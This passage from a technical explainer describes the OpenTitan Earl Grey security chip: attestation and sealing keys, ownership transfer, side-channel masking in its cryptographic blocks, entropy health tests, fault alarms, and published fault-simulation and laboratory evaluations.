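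4. It uses the UDS public key to verify CDI_0, then compares the ROM_EXT hash and version with those it accepts.
5. It uses the CDI_0 public key to verify CDI_1, then does the same for BL0 and the owner's configuration.
6. It uses the CDI_1 public key to verify the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key to verify the signature on its challenge.

The challenge prevents replay, because a recorded answer contains the number from an earlier challenge. An attacker can copy a full set of certificates from an uncompromised laptop, because they are not secret, but can't sign a new challenge without the private key.

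OpenTitan leaves the format of the last certificate to the owner, who could make a mistake. If the firmware kept one attestation key in flash across updates, new code could answer a challenge with the old code's certificate. Deriving the key again from the attestation chain avoids this.

For step 3, OpenTitan allows two arrangements. The Creator can run a certificate authority that signs every UDS certificate, so the server needs only the authority's public key. Or each chip can sign its own UDS certificate, and the server looks it up in a registry of genuine devices. A registry makes it easier to revoke one chip, or to replace its certificate after an emergency ROM_EXT update. But the server has to reach the registry securely, and outsiders must not be able to add entries to it. Either way, the owner has to trust whoever vouches for the chip. Earl Grey's firmware leaves the UDS certificate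 for an outside key to sign, which fits the certificate authority arrangement.

An owner can also sign its chips' owner certificates with its own certificate authority. It must then record which owner certificate belongs to which Creator certificate, so that it notices when the Creator revokes a Creator certificate.

### Three changes and their effects

Suppose the owner of a chip in production updates BL0, the Creator later updates ROM_EXT, and finally someone enables debugging. Debugging has two rows because it can mean running a debug build of the owner's firmware, signed with a development key, or enabling hardware debugging by moving the chip to the RMA state.

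| Change | UDS | CDI_0 | CDI_1 | Sealing keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New BL0, same signing key | Same | Same | New | Same |
| New ROM_EXT, same sealing tag | Same | New | New | Same |
| Debug build of BL0, development key | Same | Same | New, with debug flag | OwnerKey and keys derived from it change |
| Hardware debugging through RMA | Key no longer matches certificate | New, but worthless | New, but worthless | All change |

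A new ROM_EXT changes CDI_1 even if BL0 stays the same, because each attestation key depends on the one before it. The server has to accept the new ROM_EXT measurement before the update is released, or it will lock out laptops that install it.

Moving the chip to RMA changes HealthState, which goes into the first key of both chains. The chip still produces CDI_0 and CDI_1 certificates, but they lead back to a UDS key that nobody has certified, so the server rejects them.

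The second row has an exception. OpenTitan's source includes an OTP option that makes the ROM mix the ROM_EXT measurement into CreatorRootKey. With that option on, every new ROM_EXT would change the UDS key and invalidate the factory certificate. According to comments in the firmware, the UDS key should never change on a healthy, provisioned chip, which suggests shipped chips leave the option off.

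### Changing the owner

ROM_EXT gives up its access to the Creator's keys and settings before it starts BL0, so the owner's software must request certain operations from it through "boot services". The software writes a request into a small memory that keeps its contents through a reset, then resets the chip. ROM_EXT carries out the request during the next boot. A request can choose which BL0 slot to boot, raise the minimum BL0 version, start a rescue mode or change ownership. According to OpenTitan's *rom_ext.c*, ROM_EXT does not raise the minimum above the newest valid BL0 in flash, since a malicious request could otherwise leave the chip with nothing to boot.

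Ownership requests also need a signature and the chip's current nonce, a 64-bit random number that changes after every successful request, so nobody can reuse an old unlock command. The owner has separate keys for signing its configuration, unlocking the chip and activating a new configuration, so it can keep the most valuable one offline. It can also restrict the unlock key to configuration updates, so that someone who steals that key can't use it to transfer ownership of the chip.

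The ownership transfer draft that OpenTitan keeps with the firmware follows the same order as the design specification, from unlocking to activation, but adds a way to recover if something goes wrong. After the unlock, the new owner writes its signed configuration, including its public keys, to a second flash page and installs its firmware in the other half of flash. The old configuration and firmware stay in place, and ROM_EXT boots the old half if it finds no valid firmware in the new one. Once the new firmware works, the new owner signs an activation command, and ROM_EXT makes the new configuration current.

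The draft lists erasing the old owner's flash slot as an effect of activation, but marks the field for requesting the erasure as "currently unimplemented", so buyers should probably erase the slot themselves.

The firmware function that replaces OwnerSeed also updates a running hash of all previous owners' keys. On the shipped chip, the new OwnerSeed changes the CDI_0 and CDI_1 keys and every sealing key from OwnerIntermediateKey onwards. The UDS key stays the same, so the new owner can still confirm that the chip is genuine.

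Between unlocking and activation, an OpenTitan chip accepts signing keys from both the old and new owners' configurations, as *ownership.c* shows, so either owner's code may boot. ROM_EXT then measures the configuration that supplied the matching key, and CDI_1 describes that owner's setup. CDI_1 has no field for the unlocked state, so a server can't tell from the contents of the certificates alone that a transfer is unfinished. OpenTitan's older design specification instead has attestation report an unlocked chip rather than a particular owner, and requires ROM_EXT to disable the key manager before the next stage starts.

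Until ownership locks again, ROM_EXT protects sealed data by replacing the owner's sealing value with a meaningless constant, so neither owner's software can derive its normal sealing keys.

### The limits of attestation

A valid set of certificates shows which code the chip measured at boot, but not whether that code has bugs or whether someone has taken control of it since. Exploiting a flaw in running firmware doesn't change the measurement, so the chip continues to pass every check until the server stops accepting that version. For example, a chip with any of the three ROM_EXT flaws that MacDonald and colleagues found would still pass attestation.

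The certificates also cover nothing beyond BL0 and the owner's configuration. They don't cover the laptop's main processor, its operating system or the owner's later boot stages unless the owner's firmware measures those and adds them to the evidence. They also don't prove that the chip is in the laptop that sent the answer, because an attacker could forward the challenge to a genuine chip somewhere else.

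Someone who extracts a chip's UDS private key can certify any measurement. The specification gives these certificates no expiry date, so only revocation stops such an attacker. A permanent device certificate also creates a privacy problem, because it lets different services recognise the same device. OpenTitan expects owners to derive a separate identity for each service.

Attestation also lacks the post-quantum protection available to secure boot. The attestation specification uses only ECDSA and leaves other schemes to future revisions, and the firmware signs with ECDSA-P256. An attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate the UDS private key from the public key in its certificate and forge everything below it in the certificate chain, even on a chip whose boot signatures remain secure. Sealing is much less exposed because its keys come from KMAC and have no corresponding public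 keys to attack. The second-generation chip, Earl Grey 2, is to add lattice-based schemes.

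## How the cryptographic blocks and random number sources resist physical attack

Attestation and sealing work only if the chip's keys stay secret while the chip uses them, even when an attacker measures or disturbs the hardware. Earl Grey's four cryptographic blocks have different levels of protection.

| Block | What it computes | Typical uses | Side-channel protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Encryption and decryption of 16-byte blocks | Protecting the owner's data | Masking in hardware |
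| KMAC | SHA-3 hashes, with or without a secret key | Key derivation, hashing for other blocks | Masking in hardware |
| HMAC | SHA-2 hashes, with or without a secret key | Hashing public data such as firmware | None |
| OTBN | Public-key cryptography such as ECDSA and RSA | Signatures and attestation keys | Timing independent of data; masking left to the program |

According to an older edition of OpenTitan's *HMAC HWIP Technical Specification*, the HMAC block has no hardening against side channels or fault injection. This matters when the block handles secret keys, which can be up to 1,024 bits long according to OpenTitan's development documentation. KMAC is probably the better choice for firmware that authenticates messages with a long-lived secret.

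### Splitting a secret byte

Power analysis works because a circuit's power use depends slightly on the bits it handles. One measurement is too noisy to show this, but an average of thousands may not be. Masking removes the dependence by splitting the secret into random shares. Suppose the secret byte is 0xA7. The chip picks a random byte, 0x3C, and XORs the two:

0xA7 ⊕ 0x3C = 1010 0111 ⊕ 0011 1100 = 1001 1011 = 0x9B

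From then on, the hardware works with the shares 0x3C and 0x9B and never with the secret 0xA7. Each share is equally likely to be any byte, whatever the secret is, so measuring one share reveals nothing about the secret. XORing the two shares recovers it. Software that supplies its own key to the KMAC block delivers the key as two shares, according to OpenTitan's *Programmer’s Guide*.

Most of AES is easy to mask because it is linear, so the chip can process each share separately and the results still XOR to the right answer. The exception is the S-box, a fixed table that replaces each byte with another. For example, it replaces 0xA7 with 0x5C. If 0xA7 is split into the shares 0x3C and 0x9B, the S-box turns them into 0xEB and 0x14, which XOR to 0xFF instead of 0x5C. AES needs the S-box because without it an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations.

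In hardware, the difficulty comes down to computing the AND of two masked bits. Let a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁. Then:

a AND b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

An obvious way to get two output shares is to put the first two terms in one and the last two in the other. But a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ equals a₀b, which contains the unmasked b. If b is 0, this share is always 0. If b is 1, the share is 1 half the time, and average power use shows the difference. Earl Grey's AES uses domain-oriented masking, which adds a fresh random bit r to both shares:

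c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

The two copies of r cancel when the shares are combined, and until then each share looks random. The circuit stores the bracketed terms in registers before using them, because signals that arrive at slightly different times could briefly expose a secret.

### One AES encryption

OpenTitan's documentation for the shipped chip describes how the AES block encrypts data. With a 128-bit key, it goes like this:

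1. Software writes the settings twice. The hardware keeps a second copy of them and constantly compares the two.
2. The key arrives in two shares, from software or directly from the key manager. A new key can also trigger fresh seeding of the small generator that supplies the masks.
3. Software writes 16 bytes of data. The AES block splits them into two shares and XORs in the first round key.
4. The block performs nine rounds. Each one puts all 16 bytes through S-boxes, rearranges them, mixes them in groups of four and XORs in a new round key. Four further S-boxes help compute the next round key at the same time.
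5. A tenth round skips the mixing. The hardware combines the shares, outputs the result and overwrites its internal state with pseudo-random data.

The AES block outputs its result unmasked, which is fine for encrypted data but not for a key. If the key manager used AES to derive each key from the last, every new key would be unmasked in an output register. The key manager uses KMAC instead, which keeps its 1,600-bit internal state in two shares.

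Two shares stop an attacker who analyses one point of the computation at a time. A higher-order attack, which combines measurements of both shares, can still succeed but needs far more data. Running 20 S-boxes in parallel adds noise that makes such an attack harder.

Masking also reduces speed. The table compares peak rates at 100 MHz. The SHA-3 rates come from OpenTitan's *KMAC HWIP Technical Specification*, and the AES rates are calculated from the documented cycle counts. All are design figures, not laboratory measurements, and they exclude the time software needs to move data in and out.

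| Operation | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 12 cycles per block, 1.07 Gbit/s | 56 cycles per block, 229 Mbit/s |
| AES-256 | 16 cycles per block, 800 Mbit/s | 72 cycles per block, 178 Mbit/s |
| SHA3-512 | 1.75 Gbit/s | 549 Mbit/s |

Most of the AES slowdown comes from the masked S-box, which takes five cycles instead of one. OpenTitan's source also includes a single-cycle masked S-box, but the project discourages its use because it is much less resistant to side-channel attacks.

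### Public-key code on OTBN

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography use numbers of 256 to several thousand bits, which a 32-bit processor has to handle 32 bits at a time. OTBN has 32 registers of 256 bits each and can add two 256-bit numbers with one instruction, where Ibex would need at least eight additions and would have to track the carries. The public-key routines are ordinary programs, so firmware can correct one or add another without a new chip.

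A programmable processor gives attackers more to work with than a fixed circuit, so OpenTitan kept OTBN simple. It has no interrupts, and according to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* its timing never depends on the data. To sign something, Ibex and OTBN work together as follows:

1. Ibex writes the program into OTBN's 8 KiB instruction memory and the input into its 4 KiB data memory. OTBN keeps a running checksum of these writes, which Ibex compares with the value it expects.
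2. The key manager can supply a secret in two shares over a direct connection.
3. Ibex starts the program. OTBN reseeds its fast random generator and runs to the end, and Ibex cannot interrupt it or read its memory in the meantime.
4. OTBN overwrites its registers with random data.
5. Ibex looks for error codes and reads the result. It can also compare the number of instructions executed with the expected number, in case a glitch skipped some.

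Programs running on OTBN have to mask secrets themselves, using random numbers from the hardware, because the hardware does not do it automatically. A carelessly written ECDSA routine could therefore leak its key even on a chip with no defects. The hardware does help by "blanking" data paths, which means setting any path the current instruction doesn't use to zero so that secrets don't leak through it.

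Firmware also has to clear any secrets a routine leaves in data memory, because the automatic wipe after a normal run covers registers and other internal state but not the memories. Ibex can read only the first 3 KiB of data memory, so a program can keep secrets in the last 1 KiB. Firmware can order a wipe of the whole memory. OpenTitan does this by replacing the key that scrambles the memory, which makes the old contents unusable.

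OTBN stores each 32-bit word with seven check bits, which let it detect any fault that flips up to three bits. The same code could correct single-bit errors, but it would then reliably detect only two flipped bits, so OTBN never corrects errors. If a check fails, OTBN stops, wipes its registers and both memories, and stays locked until reset.

According to OpenTitan, the development branch has larger OTBN memories, with 16 KiB for instructions and 32 KiB for data. Its AES block also adds GCM, a mode that encrypts data and detects tampering.

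### From electrical noise to random numbers

Masking needs a steady supply of unpredictable numbers. An attacker who could predict the mask 0x3C would need only the other share, 0x9B, to work out the secret. Earl Grey's random numbers start in a physical noise source, which OpenTitan expects to produce about 50,000 bits a second in groups of four. The entropy source block, ENTROPY_SRC, then applies four health tests:

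- The repetition count test fails if an output repeats the same value too many times in a row.
- The adaptive proportion test fails if the share of ones is too far from half.
- The bucket test fails if any of the 16 possible four-bit groups comes up too often.
- The Markov test counts how often the bits change. It rejects a sequence such as 01010101, which has the right proportion of ones but is completely predictable.

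The US standard NIST SP 800-90B gives a formula for the cutoff in the repetition count test:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

Here α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm, and the brackets mean rounding up. H is the min-entropy of each sample, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. Go's *package entropy*, from the Go programming language, uses α = 2⁻²⁰ and H = 0.5:

C = 1 + ⌈20 / 0.5⌉ = 41

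With H = 0.5, the most likely value has a probability of about 0.71, so the chance that 40 more samples all match the first is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A perfect source of random bits has H = 1 and a cutoff of 21. OpenTitan lets firmware set the cutoff because the right value depends on the manufacturer's noise source.

At 12,500 groups a second, one-in-a-million events happen often, so a working source that only just met H = 0.5 could fail this test every few minutes. By default, the block therefore stops and raises an alert only after two failing windows in a row.

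Noise that passes the tests still isn't perfectly random, so ENTROPY_SRC uses SHA-3 to compress 2,048 bits of it into a 384-bit seed. Collecting that much noise takes about 41 milliseconds. To avoid delaying the boot, the block can first supply a seed of 384 uncompressed bits, which takes about 8 milliseconds. These figures are the defaults on the development branch.

The seeds go to CSRNG, a generator that uses AES to stretch each one into a long random sequence. The entropy distribution network (EDN) delivers the output to the blocks that need it. The AES block uses this output to seed its mask generator. OTBN can read the delivered numbers directly when it makes keys, and it reports an error if it gets the same number twice in a row or if the underlying noise failed its health tests. For masking, where speed matters more, OTBN uses the fast generator it reseeds before each run.

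The health tests can detect a broken noise source but not a deliberately rigged one. If a manufacturer replaced the noise with the output of a cipher whose key it knew, all four tests would pass. The noise circuit is proprietary, so the owner has to trust that its maker has not done this.

The tests themselves have a smaller weakness. To save chip area, OpenTitan does not keep a protective second copy of their thresholds, as it does for the AES settings. A fault that changed a threshold could effectively turn a test off, so firmware is supposed to reread the thresholds regularly.

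### Detecting faults and raising the alarm

Masking does little against an attacker who changes what the chip computes. The AES control logic detects such changes by encoding important signals much as the boot code encodes true and false. It uses three bits instead of one, 011 for "high" and 100 for "low", and any other combination raises an alarm. Three copies of the control logic run side by side, and each produces one of the bits. The main processor, Ibex, is similarly protected by a second copy running in lockstep.

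The shipped AES block protects its control logic against faults but has no countermeasures against faults in the data being encrypted. An attacker who collects enough faulty results may be able to calculate the key from them. OpenTitan expects future versions to add these countermeasures. Until then, firmware could encrypt important data twice and compare the results, though an attacker who could repeat the same fault exactly would get past that check.

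A block that detects a serious fault first takes its own protective measures. AES, for example, stops releasing data and locks up until reset. It also sends an alert to the alert handler over a pair of wires that always carry opposite values, so that tampering with one wire can be detected. The alert handler tests these connections at random intervals and treats a missing response as an alarm.

The alert handler first interrupts Ibex. If firmware doesn't deal with the interrupt in time, or if too many alerts accumulate, the handler starts an escalation with up to four phases. In an example from OpenTitan, the sixteenth alert starts the escalation, and the phases last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clock cycles. Firmware can cancel an escalation unless it has locked that option.

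Each product can assign its own responses to the phases. A test program in OpenTitan's source uses this order:

1. The processor receives an interrupt that it cannot ignore.
2. The life cycle controller enters a scrap state, which disables the chip until reset but, unlike a move to SCRAP, does not write to OTP. The controller's escalation signal makes OTBN wipe its memories and registers and puts AES into an error state.
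3. The chip resets.

The circuits that carry out these responses receive regular test signals from the alert handler. If the signals stop for too long, the circuits act on their own, so an attacker can't prevent the responses by disabling the handler.

### Simulated faults

When synthesis software turns RTL into a list of logic gates, it saves space by removing logic that looks unnecessary, which can include deliberate duplicates. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks the gates after synthesis. It makes two copies of a circuit, alters one or more gates in one copy, and uses a logic solver to search for cases where the outputs differ but no alarm goes off.

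The team applied SYNFI to the most security-critical parts of OpenTitan. The AES block had no fault protection at that point.

| Target | What the team found |
|---|---|
| AES before hardening | One fault could change the number of rounds or release an unfinished result to software |
| AES after hardening | No single or double fault released an unfinished result; about 0.02 per cent of 35 million triple faults did |
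| Life cycle controller | Jumping straight to the RMA state took seven simultaneous bit flips |
| Ibex lockstep | The comparison caught a changed instruction address, but a further fault could suppress the alarm |
| Shared counter design | Faults in the two copies' common inputs went undetected |

The AES results were serious because an unfinished encryption is much easier to break than a complete one. The team tried 31 single faults on the signal that releases the result, and 26 worked. The team then added the triplicated control logic, the three-bit signals and a second round counter that runs backwards, so that the two counts must always add up to the same total. The control logic grew to more than four times its original size but is still a small part of the AES block. These defences are in the documentation for the shipped chip.

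SYNFI also revealed that the synthesis software had weakened a defence. Before a chip enters RMA, the life cycle controller signals the flash to erase itself, using the code 1001 for "on" and 0110 for "off". The first and last bits of these codes always match, as do the middle two, so the software built two storage cells instead of four. An attacker then needed only two faults to suppress the signal. The designers fixed this by preventing the software from merging those cells.

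SYNFI's guarantees hold only for the circuit states and numbers of faults that the user specifies. It works on a list of gates, not their physical arrangement, so it can't predict which neighbouring gates one laser pulse would hit. The AES analysis covered faults only in the control logic, not in the data.

Engineers can also check masking before manufacture. *Enable formal masking verification of KMAC with Alma* (Vogel, 2022) added the files needed to examine KMAC's nonlinear core with Alma, a tool that checks masked circuits mathematically. OpenTitan already had a similar setup for AES.

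### Attacks on real chips

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, has attacked both engineering samples and production chips. Its researchers opened the packages with chemicals and precision milling, and located sensitive areas using the faint light that working circuits emit. They then measured side channels and injected faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* lists OTBN, the memories, Ibex and the cryptographic accelerators among the targets.

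Fraunhofer AISEC calls OpenTitan's security model robust, but its public account contains no measurements or list of weaknesses. Readers can't tell how many power traces an attack on AES would need, or whether any attack succeeded. The tests did find things to improve, and the institute reports "several hardening measures" that will benefit future tape-outs (new versions sent for manufacture) and deployments. It doesn't say which of these measures are in the chips already on sale.

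Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton also took part in the evaluation, and lowRISC supplied special test firmware. That probably made the attacks stronger, since the researchers didn't have to work out the chip's behaviour themselves, but it also means that the chip's developers helped assess it.

According to the account, the institute's laboratory site has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 7, the highest level of that international scheme. The certificate concerns how the institute handles its work and is not a rating of the chip.

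The project publishes the test programs and analysis tools used in these experiments, so another laboratory with chips and suitable equipment could repeat them and release the figures.
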